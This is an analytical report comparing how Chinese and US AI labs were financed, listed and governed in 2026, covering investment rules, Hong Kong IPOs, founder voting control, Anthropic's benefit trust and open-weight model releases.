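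Only investors who can't or won't hold mainland shares need to be bought out. A dollar fund near the end of its life may prefer cash. An American fund has an extra problem, because exchanging its Cayman shares for mainland ones may count as a new investment under Treasury's rule.

Moonshot was worth $35 billion after its July 2026 round, so buying out foreign investors at that valuation would have cost $350 million for each 1% of the company they held. A 10% stake would have cost $3.5 billion, as much as Moonshot raised in the whole round. Moonshot hasn't disclosed who left, what they received or who paid them. If it used some of the July money to buy them out, it had less than $3.5 billion from the round to spend on computing.

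### Have Chinese investors replaced foreign ones?

DeepSeek's two rounds showed that Chinese investors can supply enough money for the best-known labs. The new or lead investors named in Moonshot's May and July rounds are also all Chinese. It is hard to say how much foreign money the labs lost, or whether the US rules caused the loss, without a breakdown of each lab's foreign and domestic funding before and after the rules tightened. Some foreign investors might have left anyway because they feared that Beijing would stop them from cashing out.

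New money from Chinese investors can also come with conditions that dollar funds don't set. A city government such as Chengdu's, for example, might ask a lab to open an office there. A lab that loses access to dollar funds will probably depend more on state-linked investors and on platform companies such as Alibaba.

The loss of dollar funding may matter more for future labs, because local governments invested in Zhipu mostly after others had taken the early risk. If dollar funds no longer take that risk, a founder without a hedge fund or a famous model may struggle to raise the first round. The success of DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2026 is poor evidence of how new labs would fare, because investors already knew their models.

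### Foreign money through Hong Kong shares

Foreigners can still invest once a lab lists in Hong Kong. The current US rule exempts listed shares if the buyer gets only the ordinary rights of a small shareholder, and the draft keeps this exemption. The exemption also covers shares that an American agrees to buy before an IPO, if the shares change hands after the listing, according to Sidley's *Treasury Clarifies Outbound Investment Regulations with New FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities* (2026). The buyer may propose a director for election if similar shareholders can, but may not have the right to appoint one.

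Treasury reasons that private investors bring a company useful help as well as money. A venture fund may recruit staff for a lab or introduce it to customers, whereas someone who buys 100 shares on an exchange does neither. Most purchases on an exchange don't give the lab any money, because the buyer pays the previous owner. But in an IPO, the lab receives the money for new shares. An American fund could legally have bought shares in MiniMax's IPO, as Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund did.

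Sidley confirms that the 2025 US rule on private deals lets American banks underwrite listings. Goldman Sachs and Bank of America are reportedly working on Moonshot's planned listing. *Export controls went after China's chips* (Constantin, 2026) cites their work to argue that US controls left capital alone, which is right about listings but overlooks the rule on private deals.

The US government can still bar Americans from buying a particular company's listed shares. In December 2021 the Treasury did this to SenseTime, the computer-vision firm where MiniMax's founder used to work, by putting it on a separate list. SenseTime, which was about to go public in Hong Kong, delayed the offering, excluded American buyers and listed before the end of the month with the help of Chinese state-backed investors.

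## Public listings and what they demand of the labs

Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026, when neither was close to making a profit. MiniMax was just over four years old, and Yicai Global thought it might have gone from founding to listing faster than any other AI company in the world. Moonshot and DeepSeek are preparing to go public too. A listed lab can raise money from almost anyone, but it has to publish its accounts, and most of its shareholders can eventually sell their shares whenever they like.

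### Why the labs listed so early

Zhipu had a deadline to go public, because its private investors would have regained their redemption rights, which let them make the company buy back their shares, around June 2026 if it had still been private. Zhipu couldn't have repaid them all. They had invested about 8.4 billion yuan, and the company's total assets in June 2025 were $704 million (about 5 billion yuan), according to the prospectus filed under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

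Zhipu's costs were also growing much faster than its sales. Revenue rose from 57 million yuan in 2022 to 312 million in 2024, while the yearly loss grew from 144 million to almost 3 billion, according to the broker uSMART. Caixin Global (2025) attributes the loss in the first half of 2025 to the cost of developing models, especially computing.

MiniMax needed cash less urgently. It held $1.05 billion at the end of 2025, enough to cover more than four years of losses at that year's rate, excluding paper losses. But its computing costs have risen sharply since then. In August 2026 it proposed a cap of $300 million on one year of cloud purchases from Alibaba, which is more than it lost in all of 2025, again excluding paper losses.

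Another explanation is that few private funds could invest enough in a Chinese lab. American funds were mostly shut out, and city governments supplied most of Zhipu's last private round. This explanation was more convincing in January than by the summer, when DeepSeek and Moonshot raised billions of dollars privately. The two listings may have helped them do so, though, because investors pay more for shares when they can see a way to sell them.

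Officials made listing easier. Hong Kong's Chapter 18C rules are for technology companies that can't meet its usual financial tests. A company with yearly revenue of at least HK$250 million counts as "commercial", and companies with less revenue can apply under stricter conditions. MiniMax's revenue was about HK$238 million in 2024, just below that threshold, and passed it in 2025. CGTN (2026) reported that Beijing's state-owned investors bought shares in Zhipu's IPO.

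### How redeemable shares inflate a loss

Accounting rules generally treat shares that a company may have to buy back as debt, and companies often revalue this debt as the share price changes. Suppose investors pay $100 million for redeemable shares, and a year later a new funding round triples the price. The company now shows a debt of $300 million and a loss of $200 million, even though it has paid out no cash and investors think the business is doing well.

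MiniMax reported a loss of $1,872 million for 2025, of which $1,590 million (85%) came from revaluing its preferred shares and other financial liabilities. It also publishes an adjusted loss, which leaves out this revaluation, the costs of listing and the value of shares given to staff. The adjusted loss was $251 million, up slightly from $244 million in 2024.

The same debt made MiniMax look insolvent. At the end of 2025 it had liabilities of $3.74 billion and assets of $1.09 billion. Its listing document shows about 171 million preferred shares, worth roughly $3.6 billion at the IPO price, so these shares must account for nearly all of the liabilities. When MiniMax listed nine days later, the preferred shares automatically converted into ordinary ones and the debt disappeared. By this estimate, the company went from net liabilities of $2.6 billion to net assets of about $1 billion, before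 any money from the IPO.

The conversion also ended the investors' right to demand their money back, so even a lab with plenty of cash has a good reason to list.

The table compares the two companies' results for 2025. Zhipu's figures come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and are converted at 7 yuan to the dollar.

| 2025 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
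|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $103 million | $79 million |
| Research and development | $454 million | $253 million |
| Reported loss | $674 million | $1,872 million |
| Adjusted loss | $455 million | $251 million |
| Gross margin | 41% | 25% |

MiniMax's reported loss was nearly three times Zhipu's, but its adjusted loss was just over half of Zhipu's. The adjusted figure is the better measure of how fast a lab spends money.

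Much of the spending goes on rented computing. MiniMax's research costs rose by a third in 2025, mainly because it bought more cloud services to train models. Zhipu's cost of sales tripled to 428 million yuan, and the company blames computing fees. It spent only 75 million yuan on equipment and other long-lasting assets, down from 462 million the year before, so it evidently rents most of its computing too.

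### What the IPOs raised

Zhipu sold 37.4 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, which valued the company at about HK$51 billion, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm that advised the banks. The offer raised about HK$4.35 billion ($560 million). China Daily (2026) reported that members of the public applied for 1,159 times the shares set aside for them and that the price rose 13% on the first day of trading.

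MiniMax was worth almost the same at its offer price of HK$165, about HK$50.4 billion by Caixin Global's (2026) calculation. It planned to sell 25.4 million shares but sold 33.58 million, according to taibo.cn, and raised about HK$5.5 billion ($710 million). The HK$4.6 billion reported at the time of the listing is lower, probably because it excludes fees and extra shares that the banks could sell afterwards. Zhipu's HK$4.35 billion also excludes any such shares.

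Cornerstone investors bought a large part of both offers. A cornerstone investor agrees before an IPO to buy a set amount at the offer price, and usually promises to keep the shares for six months. Linklaters (2026) reported that eleven of them took HK$2.98 billion of Zhipu's shares, nearly 70% of the offer. Besides Beijing's state-owned investors, they included insurers such as Taikang Life. Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9* (2025) reported that MiniMax's cornerstone investors committed $349 million. That was about half of what the company finally raised.

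The cornerstone purchases explain why so few Zhipu shares came out of lock-up on 8 July. At the offer price, the cornerstone investors' HK$2.98 billion bought 25.6 million shares, or 5.8% of the company, and just under 6% was released. Investors from before the listing own about 90% of Zhipu, and Chinese law bars them from selling until January 2027. That law doesn't apply to MiniMax, which is a Cayman company, and many of its early investors could sell on 9 July. *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) valued the shares due for release at the two companies at $11.5 billion.

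### Share prices since January

Zhipu's shares rose almost continuously for six months. They traded at HK$575 around March, according to Alpha Spread's *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd Investor Relations*, nearly five times the offer price. In June the company's value reached about $119 billion, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI*. By early September it had fallen to $66 billion, though the shares were still worth more than nine times the offer price.

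MiniMax's IPO investors did much worse. The company was worth about HK$91 billion after its July lock-up ended, but its shares kept falling, and on 15 October both companies' shares fell more than 10% during trading. By 3 December, a MiniMax share cost roughly HK$133, a fifth below the IPO price.

MiniMax released its M4 model that day. The next morning its shares rose by as much as 48%, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026), though 钛媒体 reports that they closed up only 17%. On 7 December they traded at HK$175.2, which valued the company at about HK$62 billion ($7.9 billion), according to 伊's *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (2026). That was 6% above their starting price eleven months earlier.

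M4 probably explains only part of the rise. MiniMax joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index, a major Hong Kong index, on 7 December, and funds that track it had to buy MiniMax shares by then. Zhipu's shares also rose 20% on the morning of 4 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026). Investors seem to trade both stocks partly as a bet on Chinese AI in general, so the share prices are a poor guide to what shareholders think of any one decision.

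Zhipu's share price is also high because about 90% of its shares are locked up, leaving buyers to compete for the rest. About 15 times as many shares may become available in January 2027 as were released in July, although founders and some others may have agreed to wait longer.

### How public shareholders put pressure on a lab

A falling share price hurts a lab mainly when it needs to sell new shares, because it then has to give up more of the company to raise the same amount of money.

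Zhipu's share sale in July shows how much a lab's share price affects what it can raise. On the day its first lock-up ended, the company offered 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 each, according to a term sheet described by The Standard (2026). It hoped to raise about $4 billion. If the sale went through in full, Zhipu raised seven times as much as in its IPO by selling half as large a stake, and more than three times what all its private investors had put in over six years. At the IPO price, it would have had to issue about 270 million shares to raise that much, more than half the number that already existed.

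An IPO doesn't pay for much research, so labs have to raise more money afterwards. Zhipu set aside 70% of its proceeds, about HK$2.9 billion, for research and development. That would last around ten months at its 2025 rate of spending. MiniMax planned to spend 90% of an expected HK$3.8 billion on research over five years, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*. That is $88 million a year, a third of its research spending in 2025. MiniMax has evidently issued more shares since its IPO, because its December value and share price imply about 352 million shares, 39 million more than it had after listing. It's unclear how many of the new shares it sold for cash.

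The share price also affects staff pay. In 2025 MiniMax gave staff shares and options that it valued at $24 million, up from $7 million in 2024. If the share price halves, those awards lose value and rivals can hire the staff for less.

The evidence so far doesn't show labs dropping slow research to concentrate on sales under this kind of pressure. In 2025, while preparing to list, MiniMax cut its sales and marketing costs by 40% and increased its research spending by 34%. Zhipu increased its research spending by 45%. But the 2025 results end just before the listings, so they don't cover what either company did once it had public shareholders.

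Zhipu's price increases are harder to interpret. In February 2026 it raised the price of its coding subscription by 30%, and by March it charged 83% more for access to its models than at the end of 2025. Public shareholders would welcome this, but Zhipu also lacked the computing power to serve all its customers. Moonshot, which is private, had the same problem in July and stopped taking new subscribers. This single comparison can't separate the effect of being listed from the effect of having different customers.

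Both listed labs tell shareholders that good research and high sales go together. Zhipu says its commercial value equals the intelligence of its models multiplied by how much customers use them, and MiniMax's annual report has nearly the same formula. If they are right, shareholders have no reason to oppose research that improves models, though they would have more reason to object to work that costs money without attracting customers. Zhipu also warns investors not to expect an ordinary software company by calling itself a laboratory "driven by the faith in AGI".

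### Disclosure and legal liability

Companies listed in Hong Kong publish audited accounts every year and shorter ones every half-year. Outsiders can see from these that Zhipu spent 4.4 times its revenue on research in 2025, while DeepSeek's spending is known only from leaks. The accounts also show the gross margin for each part of the business. Zhipu's was 49% on models installed on customers' own computers, but only 19% on models it runs in the cloud.

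In Hong Kong, investors can sue a company and its directors over a misleading prospectus, and the authorities can prosecute. The exchange takes no responsibility for the accuracy of Zhipu's results, according to the first page of the document. This leaves that responsibility with the company, its auditors and the banks that sold the shares.

Liability could matter a lot to Moonshot because, according to China Money Network, US officials have accused it of taking American technology. A private company can ignore such an accusation or briefly deny it, but if Moonshot went public, it would have to describe in its prospectus any serious legal or commercial risk that follows from the accusation, and could face claims if it left out something important.

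A model release can also move a listed lab's share price, as can executives' remarks about the model. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, called M4 probably the best model in China but said that the company gave it only 50 points, 伊 reported. A listed company must also avoid telling some investors about an important release before others, which a private lab can do fairly freely. A fall in the share price gives managers a reason to announce good news early, although there is no evidence that MiniMax released M4 early for this reason.

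### Moonshot's and DeepSeek's plans

Moonshot told investors in July 2026 that it might list within six months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*). In August it denied a rumor that it would apply to list that month. Chinese media reported in early September that it had applied confidentially, and Moonshot declined to comment (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing*). In early December it was still private and planned to list in early 2027.

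The public may have little time to study Moonshot's accounts before its shares start trading. MiniMax passed its hearing at the exchange on 17 December 2025, published a prospectus four days later and began trading on 9 January. On the same timetable, Moonshot would publish its accounts less than three weeks before trading began.

Moonshot hopes to raise about $3 billion in Hong Kong, less than the $3.5 billion it raised from private investors in July. At a valuation of $50 billion, it would give up less than 6% of the company. The IPO would be more useful for letting existing investors sell and as a first step towards later share sales like Zhipu's than for the money it raises.

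Moonshot is considering a second listing in Shanghai. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes this to the company's need for cash and the long queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. Zhipu and MiniMax also plan to list on the mainland. Zhipu's Hong Kong shares fell when it announced its plan, according to a headline in Stockopedia's *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Share News*, perhaps because investors expected dilution.

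DeepSeek's plans are at an earlier stage. By 9 September the investment bank CITIC Securities had begun examining the company's business and accounts, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). The two had not signed a tutoring agreement, under which a bank prepares a company for listing while the local securities regulator watches. DeepSeek might start the formal process in 2026 but had not settled the size or date of the IPO. In December it was still preparing.

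A CITIC Securities entity later joined DeepSeek's second round, paying an estimated 8 billion yuan. The bank that is supposed to check DeepSeek's claims therefore has an affiliate that profits if the shares sell well. DeepSeek hardly needs the money from a listing so soon after raising 155 billion yuan. A listing would help its employees more, since they could eventually sell the shares from their options.

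### Do founder votes and official approval protect the labs?

Public shareholders have little chance of outvoting the founders of most of these labs. MiniMax's two founders held about 79% of the votes after its IPO, and the front of its prospectus describes it as a company controlled through weighted voting rights. If DeepSeek sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, Liang Wenfeng's stake would fall from 75% to about 68%, which would still let him change the company's articles without other shareholders' votes.

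Zhipu is more exposed to shareholder pressure, at least on paper, because its founders and the employee shareholding vehicles had only 30% of the votes after the listing. But Zhipu sold less than 9% of the company in the IPO, so public shareholders couldn't have won a vote without the private investors. This will change if those investors start selling in January.

Voting control protects a founder from being removed, but it doesn't guarantee a good price for new shares. Yan could have ignored every complaint about MiniMax in 2026, and a share sale in early December would still have raised far less than one in July. Founder control therefore protects a lab with large reserves, like DeepSeek, better than one that expects to sell shares every year.

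State-linked shareholders could reduce the pressure by keeping their shares when others sell. They promised to do so at Zhipu in July, which kept some shares off the market, but the company's value still fell from about $104 billion on the day the lock-up ended to $66 billion two months later.

Because listings need official approval, labs must satisfy regulators as well as shareholders. Listing in Hong Kong or on Shanghai's STAR Market requires registration with China's securities regulator, and a STAR Market listing also requires approval from the Shanghai exchange. Moonshot has already changed its corporate structure to satisfy officials. Zhipu and MiniMax want second listings on the mainland, so they will need official approval again. While an application is pending, a lab has strong reason to avoid anything regulators dislike, even if its shareholders would profit.

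## How ownership and control differ from US labs

Anthropic raised about $118 billion when it listed in New York in November 2026, more than three times what the four Chinese labs together are known to have raised that year. Control differs less than funding, since founders hold most of the votes at Anthropic, DeepSeek and MiniMax. But Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate body to protect the company's mission, and no Chinese lab is publicly known to have one.

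### The three US labs

OpenAI is still private, and a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls it. The company filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 but said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later ruled out a listing in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*.

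Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026, and SpaceX went public that June. Investors can no longer buy shares in xAI alone.

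### Amounts raised

The table covers share sales from January to November 2026, before fees.

| Lab | Raised (US$ billion) | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 213 | 30 in February, 65 in May, 118 at its listing |
| OpenAI | 133 to 137 | 122 in March, 11 to 15 in the autumn |
| xAI (as part of SpaceX) | At least 75 | SpaceX's IPO |
| DeepSeek | About 23 | Two private rounds, including about 3 from Liang Wenfeng |
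| Moonshot | Over 6 | Three private rounds; the size of a fourth is not public |
| Zhipu | 0.6 to 4.6 | IPO; the higher figure assumes its July share sale went through in full |
| MiniMax | At least 0.7 | IPO |

The figures for Anthropic's February round come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). *Anthropic raises $65 billion, nears $1T valuation ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that $15 billion of the May round was money cloud companies had already promised, including $5 billion from Amazon. The listing figure comes from Anthropic (2026) and excludes shares that existing owners sold.

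Nukta reports OpenAI's March round. For the autumn round, Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) gives $11 billion. Five days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed CNBC's figure of $15 billion. The SpaceX figure comes from Ruwitch's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). It overstates the money available to xAI, because SpaceX also has to fund its rockets, and it leaves out any private money xAI raised before the merger.

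US labs also give up less equity for each dollar they raise. The new shares Anthropic issued in November made up about 11% of the company. DeepSeek sold a 17% stake in its second round for about $16 billion.

### Suppliers as shareholders

Alibaba reportedly paid for part of its stake in Moonshot with cloud computing. By most accounts, Microsoft did the same in its early deals with OpenAI, though the amounts are unconfirmed. More recently, Anthropic's suppliers have invested cash in the company, which can spend it on anything but will probably spend much of it on computing from those suppliers.

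Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the IPO: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google paid about $10 billion and that the financing it had offered Anthropic fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of shares, also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered to lend it money to help pay for that equipment.

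Anthropic has agreed to take up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, according to an announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund and Anthropic investor. DeepSeek's planned data center would use about one gigawatt. Anthropic also rents chips from a competitor, xAI's owner SpaceX, much as MiniMax rents servers from Alibaba.

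The US lab Anthropic limits its business partners' voting power more than China's MiniMax does. Anthropic's partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. Alibaba's shares in MiniMax do carry votes, and Alibaba also had a seat on MiniMax's board when the company applied to list.

### Government money and government orders

Chinese labs are not mainly state-owned. State-linked investors supplied 19% of the money in DeepSeek's two funding rounds but own only about 5% of the company, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept most of the shares. At Zhipu, the eight largest local government funds owned about 15% of the company after its listing. MiniMax's largest known shareholders are its founders, Alibaba and miHoYo.

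How much of Moonshot the state owns isn't public, but the company's May and July funding rounds can't have made it state-owned. The new shares from those rounds made up about 19% of the company by the end of July, and private investors bought some of them.

US labs also take government money, mostly from foreign governments. The lead investors in Anthropic's February round included GIC and MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the US firm Coatue led OpenAI's autumn round, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026).

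The US government influences labs through orders and contracts. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, The Straits Times reported. The government lifted the limits on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in early July only some trusted US organizations could use Mythos.

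The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, which restricted federal use of its products, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for U.S. IPO Amid Race for Public Market Capital* (2026). Neither step required the government to own shares, and the Chinese government's orders don't require it either.

Some US companies have also turned away Chinese money. SpaceX barred Chinese investors from its IPO, and The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026) cites sources who said other American AI firms were doing the same. These exclusions and the US limits on investment in China leave few investors who can buy into labs in both countries before the labs go public. Gulf funds are the main exception. Abu Dhabi investors, for example, have backed both Anthropic and MiniMax.

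### Who holds the votes

Liang controls DeepSeek mainly because he still owns about 75% of it. Anthropic's seven founders own far less of their company, so they control it through a special share.

Anthropic's founders jointly hold one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The ordinary Class A shares carry the other 49.9%. The founders also own roughly 1.7 billion of the 7.7 billion Class A shares, or about 240 million each, which adds about 11 percentage points. This gives them about 61% of the votes, although they own 13% of the company.

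Each Anthropic founder has promised to give away 80% of their shares. If all seven do, they will own less than 3% of the company but still hold a majority of the votes. They would then lose little personally by turning down a profitable release. Liang would bear about three-quarters of the cost of such a decision at DeepSeek, though he may not mind.

A majority of Anthropic's founders must also agree on how to use the Class F share, or its votes split the same way as the public's. The share disappears if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. At DeepSeek, control would pass to whoever inherited or bought Liang's shares, unless a private agreement provides otherwise.

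xAI is probably closer to DeepSeek, because by most accounts Musk has majority control of SpaceX. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers the public Class A shares, which suggests that at least one other class exists. The extra votes attached to Musk's shares are unconfirmed.

### Bodies meant to protect a mission

Anthropic's founders can't choose most of its directors, even with 61% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses them through another special share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as independent, with no financial interest in the company. In October 2026, four of the five trustee seats were filled. The trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

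Anthropic created its trust because the company's legal form lets directors put the public interest ahead of profit but doesn't make them accountable to the public, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust serves a purpose instead of beneficiaries, who in a normal trust can complain if the trustees neglect them, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees also get advance notice of some major board decisions.

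The trustees don't vote on model releases. If they thought a release was reckless, they could try to persuade the directors or replace the ones they had elected, but the new directors would then have to overrule management, and the model could already be out by then. The trust therefore probably has more influence through the directors it picks in advance than through anything it could do in an emergency.

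The trust may also be easier to weaken than it looks. By most accounts, its original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. It is unconfirmed whether this rule still applies after the listing, or how the founders' votes would count under it.

The OpenAI Foundation has a large financial interest in the company it is supposed to restrain. Its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave out about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 1% rise in the value of those holdings would equal about 40 times the year's grants. The Foundation could do a lot of good with the money, but the holdings also give it a reason to want OpenAI to grow.

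By most accounts, the Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and a safety committee can stop a model's release. These powers are unconfirmed.

The evidence on Chinese equivalents is uneven:

- **DeepSeek:** None of its five shareholders resembles an independent trust.
- **Zhipu:** Each share carries one vote, and the special rights of its early investors ended when it listed. This leaves little room for a trust with its own power to appoint directors.
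- **MiniMax:** It has a corporate governance committee, which Hong Kong requires of companies whose founders have extra votes. The committee's job is to protect other shareholders, so it isn't a substitute for Anthropic's trust.
- **Moonshot:** Its governing documents aren't public, so it could have such a body without outsiders knowing.

Liang told investors that DeepSeek cares only about making its models more intelligent. He can pursue that mission without persuading a board that might disagree, but nobody else at DeepSeek has the votes to hold him to it, or to stop him if it becomes dangerous. A trust gives someone other than the founders the power to object, though it can fail if its trustees are passive or poorly informed.

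### When investors can sell

Anthropic is letting its shareholders sell in stages. Employees and some other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Another 1.3 billion shares become available in four batches between 15 December and 2 February, and about 1.7 billion more after the company publishes its 2026 results. The rest become available over the following year.

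A Chinese lab's lock-ups mostly end on a single date. Nearly everyone who invested in Zhipu before its listing can sell from January 2027, while DeepSeek's June investors agreed to wait five years. A single date puts more pressure on the share price than staggered dates would, but it also gives the lab a long period in which few investors can sell.

Venture funds in both China and the US eventually need to sell their shares. Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of Anthropic shares after the listing, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026).

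Private Chinese labs may face firmer deadlines to go public than American ones. Zhipu's investors would have regained their redemption rights if it hadn't listed by about June 2026. By most accounts, such rights are less common in US venture deals. OpenAI has put off its IPO until 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), though it has reportedly had trouble completing its autumn funding round.

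### What these structures should lead to

Comparing labs within one country, or the same lab before and after its ownership changed, is a better test of whether ownership matters than comparing the average US lab with the average Chinese lab. US and Chinese labs also differ in their access to chips, their customers and the laws they must follow.

If founder control protects DeepSeek from its investors' influence, its release and safety practices should change little after its two funding rounds in 2026. If it stops publishing the weights of its best models by the end of 2027, without new regulation or a change in Liang's stated views, that would suggest that investors without votes have more influence than their contracts give them.

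Public shareholders will probably make labs more reluctant to give away models they could sell. If so, Zhipu and MiniMax would publish fewer of their best models, or publish them later, than they did before listing in January 2026. Moonshot probably won't change in this way until it lists. Listing could improve or weaken safety practices, because shareholders may resent the cost of testing, while the risk of being sued encourages labs to disclose more. Counting the models each lab releases with published tests for dangerous abilities, before and after listing, would show which effect is stronger.

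If state shareholding adds to the government's influence, Zhipu is likely to comply sooner than MiniMax when Beijing asks for something it doesn't yet require, such as limits on foreign access to models.

A cloud company can make money by running an open model for its customers, so cloud companies that own shares in a lab shouldn't object much to open weights, but they should want early access. If Moonshot regularly gives Alibaba's cloud new models before it gives them to clouds that own no shares, Alibaba probably gets that early access because it is a shareholder.

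Anthropic's trust should make the company more willing than xAI to delay a model that fails a safety test, even when a competitor already sells something similar. Such a difference wouldn't prove that the trust caused it, because founders who create a trust may be more cautious anyway. A documented case of directors chosen by the trust overruling management would be better evidence. If management released a model despite a serious test failure and those directors did nothing, that would be evidence against the trust having this effect.

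A lab with more money can afford more safety testing, whatever its ownership structure, so the fair measure is the percentage of research spending or computing power that goes to safety. If Anthropic's percentage is no higher than Zhipu's, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and extra money haven't made safety a higher priority than it is at Zhipu.

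## Does the source of money change how models are released?

No investor is known to have made a lab close its models. By most accounts, Zhipu and MiniMax both kept publishing the weights of major models after they listed in January 2026. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights the same month it raised $3.5 billion. The Chinese government has drafted rules that would give it a say over which large models leave the country, whether or not it owns shares in the labs.

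A lab decides whether to publish a new model's weights, how soon after launch to publish them, and what to charge people who use the model on the lab's own servers. These customers reach the model through an app, a website or an API, which lets their own software send requests to it.

### What each kind of investor should want

A cloud company that owns shares in a lab can make money by hosting the lab's open model, which gives it a reason to want open weights early, but every other cloud can host the model too. Suppose it costs 60 million yuan to serve a month of customers' requests. If Alibaba is the only seller, it can charge 100 million and split the 40 million profit evenly with the lab. If four clouds compete to run an open model, the price might fall to 64 million, leaving 1 million for each of them. Alibaba would then need twenty times as much usage to earn what it got from the exclusive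 deal. It would probably like a closed model on its own cloud best, an open model second, and a closed model on Tencent's cloud least. Open weights may therefore be a compromise between rival companies that own shares in the same lab.

Different parts of the Chinese state have different aims for AI labs. The cities that invested in Zhipu seem to have wanted local subsidiaries and a successful listing, and a fund that hopes to sell its shares at a profit has no obvious reason to keep foreign customers away. Another state investor might want Chinese companies to use a model widely but foreigners to get it only on Beijing's terms. Open weights encourage wide use at home but weaken control over foreign access, because anyone abroad can download them. The ministries that care about that control can write rules instead of relying on investment.

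Public shareholders want revenue, but releasing the weights of the largest models probably loses a lab few paying customers. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, calls open-weight AI a hard way to make money, which assumes that many customers would run the model themselves instead of paying the lab. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has about 2,300 gigabytes of chip memory and costs around 19 million yuan in China. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would make them fit, but few customers will spend that much on a server to avoid a subscription.

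Other companies that host the model threaten the lab's revenue more, because they didn't pay to train it and can undercut the lab's price. A lab can limit this with its license or by publishing the weights late. By most accounts, Moonshot's license for its earlier K2 model required very large commercial users to display the Kimi name. The American cloud companies negotiating with Moonshot to host Kimi wouldn't normally need a deal if they could use the model for free. K3's license may restrict commercial hosting, or the cloud companies may want technical help.

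Liang Wenfeng controls the votes at DeepSeek, so he can decide whether it releases its models openly. By most accounts, he said in 2024 that DeepSeek would keep its models open and that doing so helped attract researchers. But the goal he gave investors in May 2026, making models more intelligent, doesn't commit him to sharing them. He could stop releasing them if he came to think that selling closed models would pay for better research.

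### Releases before and after the money

The table compares major models released before and after each lab's main funding event. It includes Alibaba's Qwen as a reference point because Alibaba had been a listed company for years before any of these releases. The MIT license lets anyone use, change and sell a model, and a modified MIT license adds some conditions.

| Lab and funding event | Model | Weights | License | Delay before weights |
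|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: first outside money, June 2026 | Before: V4 (April 2026) | Open | MIT | Unconfirmed |
| | After: no new flagship confirmed | | | |
| Moonshot: $3.5 billion round, July 2026 | Before: Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | Modified MIT | None |
| | During: Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | Unconfirmed | 11 days |
| | After: Kimi K3.1 Pro (by December 2026) | Open | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
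| Zhipu: listing, January 2026 | Before: GLM-4.7 (December 2025) | Open | MIT | None |
| | After: GLM-5 (February 2026) | Open | MIT | None |
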